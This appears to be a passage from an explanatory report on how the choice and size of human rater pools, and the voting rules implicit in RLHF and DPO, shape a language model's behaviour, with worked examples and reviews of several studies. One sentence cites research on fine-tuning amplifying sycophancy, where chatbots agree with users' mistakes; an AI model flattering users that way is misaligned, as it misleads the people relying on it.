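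Researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology reached a different conclusion for subjective tasks by simulating tests in which one model matched human ratings better than another, then looking for the cheapest design that could reliably tell the two apart. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) found that even five to ten ratings per item were too few for many common measures, and that as many as 100 could be worthwhile on a fixed budget. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) found that a total of 1,000 ratings or fewer was enough for every dataset on at least one measure, almost always with more than ten raters per item.

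These findings are consistent with the formula because they mostly concern a different goal. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) explain that more items generally help researchers test whether a model matches the majority vote, while more raters help them test whether it matches the range of opinion on each item. A single rating per item cannot measure that range.

Those simulations treated every rating as coming from a new person, but a strict rater tends to be strict across items. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, accounted for this by tracking who gave each rating. On one measure of the range of opinion, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 for Google's DICES conversations and from 9 to 20 for a set of social media comments. For the comments, the total number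 of ratings on that measure also doubled, from 500 to 1,000.

### How many people does the whole pool need?

When a few raters supply much of the data, the number of names on the payroll overstates the variety of opinion in it. A common correction is

effective number of raters = 1 / (sum of each rater's squared share of the ratings)

If five people in a pool of 40 raters supply half the ratings, each of the five has a share of 10%, and each of the other 35 has about 1.4%. The squared shares add up to 0.057, so the pool is equivalent to about 17.5 raters who contribute equally. If 30% of the people a developer might hire hold some view, its share in a random pool of 40 equal contributors would typically be off by about seven percentage points. In the uneven pool, the typical error is 11 points, and collecting more ratings from the same people won't reduce it.

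Roughly 20 workers supplied about 80% of the comparisons in Anthropic's 2022 data. By the same formula, the effective number of workers can't have been much above 31, however many people supplied the rest.

Similarity between raters further reduces the effective number of raters. If raters fall into equal-sized groups of n, and ratings within each group have a correlation of ρ, the effective number is the total number of raters divided by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. In an example from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 1,000 raters in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. Nobody has measured this correlation for chatbot raters, but a shared employer, training or chat room could plausibly produce one.

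Small pools can also miss minorities altogether. If a group makes up 2% of the population, a random pool of 40 raters has a 45% chance of including no one from that group, compared with about 5% for a pool of 150.

All of these calculations describe chance error, which shrinks as a developer adds raters. Adding raters does not reduce skew, which comes from where the developer finds them. Suppose 60% of the public prefers answer A, but only 45% of the people who apply for rating work do. A panel of three applicants will choose B 57% of the time, a panel of 25 will do so 69% of the time, and a panel of 101 will do so 84% of the time. Larger panels reflect applicants' views more accurately, so they are more likely to choose the opposite answer to the public's.

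## Mathematical results on merging conflicting preferences

A large rater pool measures its own split of opinion accurately. Several theorems describe what training then does with that split.

A chatbot advises students applying to college. Answer A skips financial aid, while answer B explains the Pell Grant, a US government grant for low-income students. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses this scenario, but the numbers here are invented. Suppose 60% of raters don't need the grant and slightly prefer A, which gives them a benefit of 1. The other 40% need it and get a benefit of 5 from B. Nobody benefits from the answer they like less.

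| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| **Share of raters who choose it** | 60% | 40% |
| **Average benefit per rater** | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 | 0.4 × 5 = 2.0 |

If every rater always picks the answer they prefer, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores predict that A wins 60% of the time. The reward model therefore scores A higher than B by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405, although B does more than three times as much good on average. This happens because raters recorded which answer they preferred but not by how much.

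### Scores follow the Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved a general version of this result. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's income. They showed that when hidden context differs between raters, standard preference learning ranks answers by their Borda count, named after the 18th-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. An answer's Borda count is

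the average, over all the other answers, of the share of raters who prefer it

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of this research, give a short proof:

1. Training adjusts an answer's score until no small change would improve the fit. At that point, the average win rate that the scores predict for the answer equals its actual average win rate, which is its Borda count.
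2. Against a fixed set of opponents, a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate.
3. An answer with a higher Borda count must therefore have a higher score.

The Borda count depends only on each rater's ranking of the answers, not on how much the rater prefers one answer to another, so a benefit of 5 counts no more than a benefit of 1.

The theorem assumes unlimited ratings, pairs of answers drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. Real reward models learn from a few comparisons per prompt, often one, and raising one answer's score in a neural network tends to raise the scores of similar answers. Training would therefore approach the Borda ranking under ideal conditions, but real scores may differ from it. In a simulation with a single hidden yes-or-no variable, Siththaranjan and colleagues found that the learned scores closely followed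 the Borda count and differed from average benefit.

### A third answer can change the winner

The Borda winner is always the majority's choice with two answers, but may not be with three. If a third answer, C, is a clumsier version of B that also explains the grant, everyone prefers B to C. The 60% then rank the answers A, B, C and the 40% rank them B, C, A, so B wins the Borda count even though the majority prefers A.

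| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer A** | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| **Answer B** | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| **Answer C** | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B now has the highest Borda count, even though nobody has changed their mind about A and B. If raters compare all three pairs equally often, the best-fitting score for B is about 0.31 higher than A's. In this case the change happens to favor the more beneficial answer, but a clumsy copy of A would have helped A in the same way. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models produce many near-duplicates, so an answer's score can depend on how many variants of it end up in the data. They also describe the classic criticism that Borda can favor bland answers that most people find acceptable over ones that some people love and others hate.

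The result changes again if the developer takes a majority vote on each pair before training, which Halpern and colleagues describe as common. The scores then rank answers by how many majority contests they win, which is known as the Copeland rule. A wins both of its contests and returns to first place, so this data-cleaning step determines whether the chatbot mentions the grant. With only A and B, every label would favor A, and the best-fitting gap between their scores would be infinite unless something else in training limited it.

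Borda also gives raters a reason to lie, as Siththaranjan and colleagues note. If just over a third of A's supporters claimed to prefer C to B, A would regain the lead. Paid raters who don't know how the developer uses their ratings are unlikely to try this, but organized users rating a public chatbot might.

Scores can't represent some sets of preferences. For example, most raters may prefer A to B, most B to C, and most C to A, which is called a Condorcet cycle. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Liu and colleagues that such cycles become almost certain as the rater pool grows. This can't be true in general, because with three answers and every ranking equally likely, the chance of a cycle levels off at about 9% as the number of raters grows. The result presumably also depends on having many answers.

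### When choices are not enough

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the scores do rank answers by average benefit if each rater's benefit from an answer equals the answer's average benefit plus random variation that is independent and follows the same distribution for every answer. This condition might be roughly true when raters differ only through small lapses of attention. It fails in the grant example because people's benefits from B vary much more than those from A.

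They also proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from choices alone. If the strengths in the example were reversed, the 60% would get a benefit of 5 from A and the 40% would get a benefit of 1 from B. The vote would still be 60 to 40, but the average benefits would be 3.0 for A and 0.4 for B. A method that uses only the votes must produce the same ranking in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them.

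Average benefit is a debatable standard. It assumes that one person's benefit of 5 is five times as large as another person's benefit of 1, but nobody knows how to measure this. It also gives extra weight to people with extreme preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to them could be dangerous.

### How fine-tuning magnifies a small lead

A gap of 0.405 is modest, but fine-tuning can turn it into near certainty. After ideal reinforcement learning with penalty strength β,

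odds of A over B = starting odds × (0.6/0.4)^(1/β)

If the starting model gives A and B equally often, the tuned model gives A 60% of the time at β = 1. At β = 0.1, the odds of A are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so the model gives A 98% of the time.

| How often the starting model gives A | After tuning, β = 1 | After tuning, β = 0.5 | After tuning, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
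| 10% | 14% | 20% | 87% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 2.2% | 37% |

The neutral starting model gives people an average benefit of 1.3. Tuning lowers this to 1.16 at β = 1 and to 0.62 at β = 0.1, because the model gives the less beneficial answer more often. Including answer C in the ratings would reverse the outcome, and at β = 0.1 the model would give B about 95% of the time.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same effect. In *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules*, Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026) proved that DPO's exact solution has the same form, provided that no set of answers wins every comparison against the rest. This condition held for 1,320 of 1,399 sets of preferences in CoVal, an OpenAI dataset.

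Raters' preferences can conflict even when they all value both helpfulness and harmlessness, because they may weigh the two differently. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows that a model trained on one set of weights, with a small enough penalty, concentrates on the top answer under those weights. This makes the model worse for anyone whose weights favor a different answer.

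### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, begin with the extreme case, in which a model trained with no penalty on a 51–49 split gives the majority's answer every time. They call the near-disappearance of minority views "preference collapse" and attribute it mainly to the starting model. It can happen even at β = 1. In the last row of the table above, a model that starts by giving A 1% of the time ends at 1.5%, although 60% of raters chose A.

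A small β therefore exaggerates the raters' lean, while a large one preserves the starting model's lean. No single β can reproduce the raters' split on every prompt, because the starting model's odds vary between prompts. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) applies the same formula to chatbots that agree with users' mistakes, and finds that fine-tuning hardly amplifies this behavior where the starting model is already confident.

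Xiao and colleagues checked how lopsided starting models' probabilities are by generating pairs of answers with two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The starting model often assigned one answer in a pair a vastly higher probability than the other, whereas the reward model's preferences were more even. Length may be one reason. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its words or word fragments, so longer answers are generally much less probable.

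The reward model's scores may also reflect value biases from its base model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that reward models built on different base models differed in their values, even with identical preference data.

To prevent collapse, Xiao and colleagues replace the usual penalty with a bonus for varied output. The ideal model then gives each answer with a probability proportional to the exponential of its score, so a 60–40 split among raters becomes a 60–40 split in the model's answers. They prove that only this bonus, apart from terms that don't affect the solution, produces this match. The proof assumes that the model can represent any set of probabilities and that training finds the best one.

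The simple version of this method failed on real text. OPT-1.3B stopped writing natural-sounding sentences, and its perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable a text is) rose from about 7 to 2,344. Most possible strings of words are gibberish, so a bonus for variety encourages a model to produce gibberish. The revised version gives the bonus only for answers that are reasonably probable under the starting model, and keeps the usual penalty for the rest.

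With β = 1, the revised method reduced a measure of the mismatch between Llama-2-7B and its reward model from 2.23 to 1.57, but the average length of Llama's answers rose from 108 to 254, which users may not want. With β = 0.1, the mismatch fell less, from 1.53 to 1.33. The researchers intend exact matching only for questions with no single correct answer. Even for those questions, it matches the reward model rather than the public, and it doesn't maximize average benefit. In the grant example, a 60–40 mix gives an average benefit of 1.16, compared with 1.3 from choosing at random.

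### A rater pool that leans the other way

A rater pool can prefer B to A by 55 to 45 even when the population prefers A to B by the same margin. This could happen, for example, if 70% of one group and 30% of another prefer A, and the first group makes up 62.5% of the population but only 37.5% of the pool. Rater pools are typically convenience samples that over-represent some groups, according to Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*.

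With a neutral starting model, the odds of B are (0.55/0.45)^(1/β):

| Penalty strength β | Model trained on the population: share of B | Model trained on the pool: share of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 27% | 73% |
| 0.1 | 12% | 88% |

A ten-point difference in opinion between the population and the pool becomes a 76-point difference in the model's behavior at β = 0.1.

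Such a large gap between groups may be unusual, since many measured differences are smaller. Suppose two groups are the same size, and 45% of the first and 55% of the second prefer B. If three quarters of the raters come from the second group, 52.5% of raters prefer B, and a model tuned at β = 0.1 gives B 73% of the time. A model trained on the whole population's preferences would give each answer half the time.

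Skew still matters most where opinion is closely divided. The formula describes training that reaches its ideal endpoint, but developers can stop earlier. Xiao and colleagues note that stopping earlier reduces the bias from the starting model but doesn't eliminate it. It should also weaken the effect of a skewed pool, since the model has moved less toward the pool's preferred answer.

### How far a model can fall short

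The grant example is one invented case. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, asked how bad the worst case can be. They adapted a measure from voting theory:

distortion = average benefit from the best permitted model / average benefit from the trained model

Both models must stay within the same distance of the starting model. A method's distortion is the largest value of this ratio across all populations, so a distortion of 2 means that people may get only half of the achievable average benefit. In the grant example at β = 0.1, the ratio is about 3.2.

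Gölz and colleagues assume that raters make random errors, and make fewer of them when they care more. With benefits on a scale from 0 to 1, each rater's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with s times the difference in benefit in place of the score gap. The number s measures how sharply choices follow benefits. (The researchers call it β, but it has nothing to do with the penalty strength.)

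Under this assumption, the benefits of 1 and 5 in the grant example become 0.2 and 1 on the new scale. With s = 5, A's supporters choose A only 73% of the time, while B's supporters choose B more than 99% of the time. A gets 44% of the votes, so the reward model now favors B. Errors can help because they make the ratings partly reflect the strength of preferences. But the assumption also gives every rater the same s, and a careful rater with weak preferences may give the same ratings as a careless one with strong preferences.

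Even so, some loss is unavoidable. Suppose 19% of people get a benefit of 1 from one special answer and nothing from the many ordinary ones, while everyone else gets 0.1 from each ordinary answer and nothing from the special one. At s = 4.6, raters split 50–50 on every pair, so the votes don't reveal which answer is special, even though its average benefit is 0.19 and that of each ordinary answer is 0.08. This argument applies when each person rates only one pair. If each person rates several, an elaborate method might detect the pattern, but Gölz and colleagues proved that many standard voting rules, including Borda, still could not avoid the loss.

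They then compared the usual methods with Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed. This method looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in more than half of comparisons, without using scores.

| | Any distance from the starting model allowed | Limited distance from the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| **Nash learning** | About s/2 | About s/2 |
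| **Reward model with reinforcement learning, or DPO** | At least about s for large s; at most on the order of s² | Can grow exponentially with s, or have no upper limit, depending on how pairs are chosen |

*Worst-case distortion, with unlimited ratings*

The worst-case distortion of Nash learning is exactly (s/2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s)), and no method can guarantee a lower one when each person rates one pair. If raters choose the worst answer over the best 1% of the time, s is about 4.6 and the distortion is at most 2.34, so people get at least 43% of the achievable benefit. For the usual methods with no distance limit, the proven upper bound on distortion at the same s is the square of 2.34, about 5.5.

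The proofs show why the bounds differ. A mix that no other mix can beat at least ties with the most beneficial one, so the formula for raters' choices limits how much less beneficial it can be. Borda instead compares each answer with an average opponent, so its proof must convert win rates into benefits twice, which squares the bound.

A limit on how far tuning can move a model creates a further problem for reward models. If raters mostly compare answers A and B with a third answer, C, that the limit lets the tuned model give only rarely, the scores of A and B depend on how they do against C. B can then score higher than A because a few people love B enough to choose it over C, even though A would do more good on average. The tuned model has to choose between A and B, so it chooses B because of the higher score.

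This worst case depends on raters comparing answers that differ greatly from those the starting model would give. Developers who collect new ratings on their latest model probably avoid the most extreme mismatches, but reusing old ratings, as Meta did for Llama 3, could bring some of them back. Gölz and colleagues do not establish how bad the distortion can be when the compared answers come from the starting model. They also analyze one prompt at a time and assume that the model can assign any probabilities to its answers.

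Nash learning doesn't solve the original grant problem either. If raters always choose their favorite, A beats B by 60 to 40, and Nash learning without a penalty chooses A every time. The guarantee for Nash learning weakens as s grows and raters make fewer errors, and it disappears when they make none. The guarantee also covers only the average across raters, so a small group could do badly.

### Guarantees for groups, and their costs

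Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extended the guarantee to groups. Their method lets the model answer differently depending on which groups a user belongs to, and it achieves the same worst-case bound within every group at once, even if the groups overlap. Smaller groups require more ratings. The bound approaches 1, meaning no loss, if nearly everyone in a group has the same favorite answer and the model is allowed to give it every time.

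If the college chatbot had data on who needed the grant, it could give A to the 60% and B to the 40%. The average benefit would be 2.6, compared with 2.0 for giving everyone B.

Brodkey and colleagues tested their method on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person. For the worst-off group, distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. Tastes in coffee are very different from moral views, and the method requires the model to know a user's groups. They also proved that the method can't improve on the general bound if group membership is unrelated to preferences. Age, gender and ethnicity usually predict individual ratings poorly, so groups based on needs, such as whether someone requires financial aid, would probably help more.

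Holliday and colleagues found that Nash learning also has drawbacks. If raters move an answer up in their rankings, the model should not become less likely to give it. DPO always meets this condition, but Nash learning can violate it when the penalty is below a certain strength. The result of Nash learning can also depend on the order in which a developer trains on separate batches of ratings, which matters to companies that train in rounds. In theory, DPO doesn't have this problem. However, adding a rater who ranks an answer first can make a DPO-trained model less likely to give that answer, which can't happen under the standard version of Borda that assigns probabilities. The researchers checked all of these proofs with the proof assistant Lean, but the proofs do not account for how a neural network generalizes from one answer to similar ones.

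No method discussed here does best on every criterion, but developers don't have to accept Borda by default. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) derives training objectives that approximate other voting rules, including Copeland and the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual choices. Other methods try to detect disagreement, as distributional preference learning does, or to protect the worst-off group, as MaxMin-RLHF does.

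## Experiments that train models on different groups' ratings

In theory, training can turn a slight preference shared by a group of raters into a large difference in a model's behavior. Researchers can test this by training copies of one model on different groups' ratings of the same answers and comparing the copies. Few published experiments come close to this design, because most also change something else, such as the answers, the instructions or the starting model.

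### New raters for InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI ran an early test of whether InstructGPT had learned only its own raters' preferences or more general ones. They asked raters who had supplied no training data to compare InstructGPT with GPT-3. These new raters preferred InstructGPT about as often as the original raters did.

The researchers also divided the original raters into five groups. They trained a reward model on four groups, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until they had left out each group once. The reward models predicted 69.6% of the left-out raters' choices, compared with 72.4% for raters in the training data.

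A drop of 2.8 points is small, but it is weak evidence about whether the raters' backgrounds mattered. The new raters came from the same vendors as the old ones, and the five groups were drawn from one pool. If most raters in that pool leaned the same way on abortion, a reward model trained on four fifths of them would predict the remaining fifth's ratings well. The test shows that OpenAI's raters resembled one another, but it gives little evidence of how they compare with other people.

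Even complete disagreement on moral questions would have been hard to see in these figures, because only about 1.1% of the tagged prompts asked for a moral judgment. If the left-out raters had made the opposite choices on all of those prompts, the reward model's accuracy on them would have fallen from 72% to 28%. Overall accuracy would have dropped by only about half a point, less than the uncertainty of ±0.9 points on the 69.6% figure.

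The comparison with GPT-3, a base model, was also easy. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model 85% of the time, a choice that people with very different politics could agree on. Ouyang and colleagues called the experiment preliminary and wanted more work on broader groups of users and on prompts where people disagree.

### Training on one group at a time

Ali and colleagues came much closer to the ideal design. They split their ratings of answers about gender by group and used DPO to fine-tune a separate copy of each model on each group's ratings. They compared women with men, liberals with conservatives, and White with Black participants, using the same number of ratings from both groups in each comparison. They repeated this on seven models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters.

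OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then rated the toxicity of the models' answers from 0 to 1 and marked each answer as emotionally aware or not.

| Ratings used for training | Compared with | Measure | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women's | Men's | Toxicity | −0.035 | 0.002 |
| Liberals' | Conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +0.049 | 0.010 |
| White participants' | Black participants' | Emotional awareness | +0.046 | 0.001 |

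The 0.049 difference means that GPT-4o-mini judged about five more answers in every hundred to be emotionally aware. These differences are modest, but they suggest that a model can pick up a group's leanings when trained on its ratings.

The statistics make the result look more secure than it is, because all seven models learned from the same pair of datasets. The two groups mostly rated different answers, so the women's ratings could happen to cover more informative answers than the men's. In that case, all seven models would shift in the same direction, and their agreement would not be evidence about women and men in general.

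Some of the datasets were also very small. The study had 138 Black participants, who could have supplied at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness, and 208 conservatives, who could have supplied at most 1,040. Splitting one group at random and training a model on each half would help show how much two models differ by chance. The experiment had no such control, so it is hard to know how much of a 0.046 difference is due to chance.

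The models were unusual too. All seven were "uncensored" versions, which their makers had trained or altered to rarely refuse requests. Two of them scored no better than chance on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. A developer's own model, with extensive safety training, might respond differently to a few hundred ratings about gender.

### Did the effects stay in one dimension?

Ali and colleagues also tested whether a group's influence carried over from one dimension to the other. Models trained on women's toxicity ratings were not significantly more emotionally aware than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' or White participants' ratings of emotional awareness were not significantly less toxic than their counterparts. The researchers concluded that the effects were specific to each dimension.

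Their other results complicate this. When they trained on everyone's ratings together, the two dimensions were closely linked:

| Trained on ratings of | Change in toxicity | Change in emotional awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | −0.243 | +0.068 |
| Emotional awareness | −0.146 | +0.083 |

If the gap between the women's and men's models had carried over proportionally to emotional awareness, the difference there would have been about 0.01, which is too small for the experiment to detect. Finding no difference is therefore no evidence that toxicity ratings affect only toxicity.

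The other two comparisons are more informative. If the effect were proportional, the liberal and White models should have been about 0.08 less toxic than the models they were compared with, a difference probably large enough to detect. Perhaps these groups differ in what they count as emotional awareness in ways unrelated to toxicity.

### Why lenient raters can have less effect

Black and conservative participants gave higher scores for emotional awareness than White and liberal participants did, but the models trained on Black and conservative participants' ratings scored lower.

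A likely explanation, which Ali and colleagues did not test, is that DPO learns from differences between answers. A rater who is generous to every answer shows the model less about which ones are better. Suppose that people judge a good answer and a clumsy one simply as aware or not aware, and that the odds of a favorable judgment are 1.44 times as high in a lenient group as in a strict one. That is the ratio Ali and colleagues measured between Black and White participants. If we compare one person's verdict on the good answer with another person's verdict on the clumsy one, the results are:

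| | Strict group | Lenient group |
|---|---|---|
| **Call the good answer aware** | 80% | 85% |
| **Call the clumsy answer aware** | 50% | 59% |
| **Good answer wins** | 40% | 35% |
| **Clumsy answer wins** | 10% | 9% |
| **Tie** | 50% | 56% |

Both groups prefer the good answer four times as often as the clumsy one, so they have the same taste. But DPO learns nothing from ties, and the lenient group gives more of them, so the same number of ratings yields about an eighth fewer usable pairs. With limited data, the model trained on the lenient group's ratings will change less.

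This happens only if raters already approve of most answers. If the strict group had approved of 50% of good answers and 20% of clumsy ones, leniency would have produced more usable pairs. Real ratings on a five-point scale also produce fewer ties. Still, the example shows that models trained on different groups' ratings can differ because one group uses the scale differently, even when both groups agree about which answers are better. A developer could mistakenly conclude from the weaker result that the lenient group cares less about emotional awareness.

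### Who judges the result?

The results also depend on how GPT-4o-mini scores toxicity and emotional awareness. To check the scores, Ali and colleagues had two experts assess 50 answers, and the experts' judgments matched the model's 85% of the time. With 50 answers, the true agreement rate could plausibly be from about 75% to 95%.

A more basic problem is that a single judge's scores can't show whether each model suits the people whose ratings trained it. GPT-4o-mini's standard for emotional awareness may be closer to that of White liberals than to that of Black or conservative participants. If so, the models trained on White and liberal participants' ratings would score higher simply because they learned a standard closer to the judge's. Black participants might still find the model trained on their own ratings more emotionally aware than the one trained on White participants' ratings.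 Asking each group to rate both models' answers would show whether each model suits its own raters, which is what matters most to the argument for diverse raters.

The prompts' focus on gender also limits the findings, because women and men might disagree more about gender than about recipes or taxes.

### Does it help to keep the disagreement?

The same study compared five methods of aggregating conflicting toxicity ratings. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by about 53% more than a majority vote did, which Ali and colleagues took as evidence that disagreement carries useful information. But the methods also leave very different amounts of data. The researchers do not give a count for each method, so the counts in this table are estimates from the 5,475 toxicity ratings, the 1,761 rated answers, and the roughly 15% of answers on which everyone agreed.

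| Aggregation rule | Approximate number of labels | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all ratings | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Rounded average | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| One rater's score | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Unanimous answers only | 260 | −0.039 |

The number of labels can't fully explain the results. Averaging the ratings works almost as well as keeping them all, even though it leaves about a third as many labels. It also works much better than a majority vote, which leaves the same number of labels as averaging.

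But the success of averaging counts against the idea that preserving disagreement is what helps, because an average discards the disagreement. Three ratings of 3 produce the same label as a 1, a 3 and a 5. Both averaging and keeping all the ratings let every rater's score affect the training data. This reduces the noise from individual ratings, and would even if the raters had no real differences of opinion.

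Majority voting probably did badly because three raters choosing from five options often produced no majority. If they chose 2, 4 and 5, for example, Ali and colleagues picked one of those scores at random. The label was then a single rater's score, which would explain why majority voting did hardly any better than using one rater throughout. Majority voting might have done much better with 15 raters per answer, or with only two options.

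Dropping every answer on which raters disagreed produced the worst result, but it also left by far the least data. The researchers could have separated the two causes by training a model on 260 randomly chosen answers. If that model had also barely improved, the shortage of data would have explained the poor result.

Lower toxicity is also a strange measure of whether a method respects disagreement, because it shows how far the model moved in one direction. If a minority of raters had liked the toxic answers, a method that represented them faithfully would have reduced toxicity less. To show that a method preserves minority views, researchers would have to check whether the model sometimes gives the answers the minority preferred.

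Even with these doubts, the experiment is useful for comparing the raters' influence with that of other choices:

| Change in training | Difference in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | 0.035 |
| A five-point scale instead of a two-point one | 0.044 |
| All ratings instead of a majority vote | 0.084 |
| DPO instead of GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning | 0.139 |
| All ratings instead of unanimous ones only | 0.203 |

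Replacing all the male raters with women would have changed toxicity less than changing how the ratings were combined. These figures come from small datasets and particular settings, and GRPO might have done better with more tuning. The choice of raters seems to matter more for emotional awareness, where the gap of 0.049 between the models trained on liberals' and conservatives' ratings is more than half of the 0.083 improvement from training on everyone's ratings.

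### Raters from four countries

A small, exploratory study at Stanford looked for subtler effects by testing whether ratings of everyday conversations would teach a model the opinions common in the raters' country. The researchers selected about 600 pairs of answers per country from PRISM conversations with American, British, Chilean and Mexican participants, leaving out conversations about politics or values. They then used DPO to fine-tune a separate copy of a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on each country's pairs.

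On 2,556 questions from international opinion surveys, none of the four models reliably matched its own country's opinion better than the other models did. The British model matched American opinion slightly better than the American model did. All four models were closer to American and British opinion than to Chilean and Mexican opinion.

The researchers did find slight differences in style. The American model used more colons and the British one more question marks. However, only three of the 22 features they measured differed, and about one would be expected to differ by chance. A classifier that used these features to tell the two models apart was right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

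The study is too small to rule out an effect, since it used one tiny model and a few hundred pairs per country. PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, so the four datasets differed in their prompts as well as their raters. One would also expect this result if a model can learn from ratings only the values that the rated answers express. For example, a rater's choice between two descriptions of a hotel reveals very little about their views on immigration.

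### When both answers express the same values

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and tracked the models' positions during training. At regular intervals, each model answered 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration. GPT-4o estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic.

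The example answers that a model imitates at the start of fine-tuning had a large and rapid effect. The researchers used two popular sets of examples, neither meant to teach values. About 72% of the relevant answers in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, were neutral, while 67% of those in Alpaca, a set of model-written examples, were supportive. Training a Llama model on WildChat raised its average probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training the same model on Alpaca instead raised its average probability of giving a supportive answer by 0.15.

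The researchers then trained the models on preference data from Anthropic's 2022 comparisons, which people rated, and UltraFeedback, which a model rated. They report that this changed the models' positions very little, because the preferred and rejected answers in most pairs took similar positions and differed mainly in length, tone or style. A rater with strong views on immigration can't convey them to the model by choosing between two neutral answers.

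"Very little" is a generous description of some of the results. These are the changes in support after training on UltraFeedback:

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Climate change | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

PPO is the reinforcement learning algorithm that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, and SimPO is a variant of DPO that does not compare the trained model with the starting model. Preference data had a smaller overall effect than WildChat, but SimPO still increased support on immigration by more than Alpaca had.

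Bhatia and colleagues tested what preference data can do when the answers really conflict. They had a model write a supportive and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. The supportive answer always won in one version of the dataset and always lost in the other. This is like comparing two imaginary, unanimous rater pools with opposite views.

On immigration, the effect depended heavily on the training method. When the supportive answers were the preferred ones, DPO shifted the Llama model toward support by 0.53 and SimPO by 0.15, while PPO had almost no effect. When the opposing answers were preferred, DPO moved the model only partway toward opposition, because earlier training had made opposing answers unlikely. PPO had a larger effect when the penalty for moving away from the starting model was weaker, so its near-zero result reflects the settings as well as the method.

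Real rater pools are never this divided, so these experiments show roughly how much raters could skew a model's values in an extreme case. Even then, a developer could largely prevent the skew with a strong penalty, or by showing raters pairs of answers that take the same position.

### Raters who write answers

These results suggest that the people who write answers may influence a model's values more than the raters who compare them. For InstructGPT, the same people did both. If Bhatia and colleagues are right, their opinions were most likely to reach the model through the demonstrations they wrote, but the test with left-out raters covered only the rankings.

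A model can also absorb writers' values indirectly, by training on another model's answers. WildChat's neutral answers came from an OpenAI model whose reviewers had instructions not to take sides on controversial topics. A developer who trains a new model on those conversations is likely to copy the results of OpenAI's policy, even without hiring raters.

*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) uses OpinionGPT, a model with 11 small add-ons, each trained only on text from one demographic group, such as Germans, conservatives or old people. This design is good for imitating a group, but it can't isolate the effect of ratings, because writers choose their own topics and words, while raters can only choose among the answers they are given.

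### The same ratings on different base models

Experiments can also hold the ratings fixed and change the model that learns from them. Christian and colleagues did this with reward models, which developers build by adapting an existing language model. They first examined ten leading public reward models, some based on Google's Gemma and others on Meta's Llama. They gave each model questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded its scores for many one-word answers.

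The team had earlier studied two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data. The one based on Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the one based on Llama to variations of "Freedom". Among the ten models, those based on Llama likewise ranked words about achievement and independence higher, and those based on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher. On average, the Gemma models' ten highest-scoring words included five about relationships and none about achievement, while the Llama models' included 3.7 about relationships and 2.3 about achievement.

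The researchers found the same difference in the original Llama and Gemma models, both before and after their developers had fine-tuned them. The fine-tuned versions had learned from Meta's and Google's own preference data, but the difference was already there after pre-training, so the companies' raters can't have been its original source.

Christian and colleagues tested whether more ratings would remove the gap between Llama and Gemma by training their own reward models from each, with identical data and settings. On about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped shrinking. They also trained on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 comparisons from another source. More data helped, but mitigating the gap seemed to require roughly 100,000 comparisons or more.

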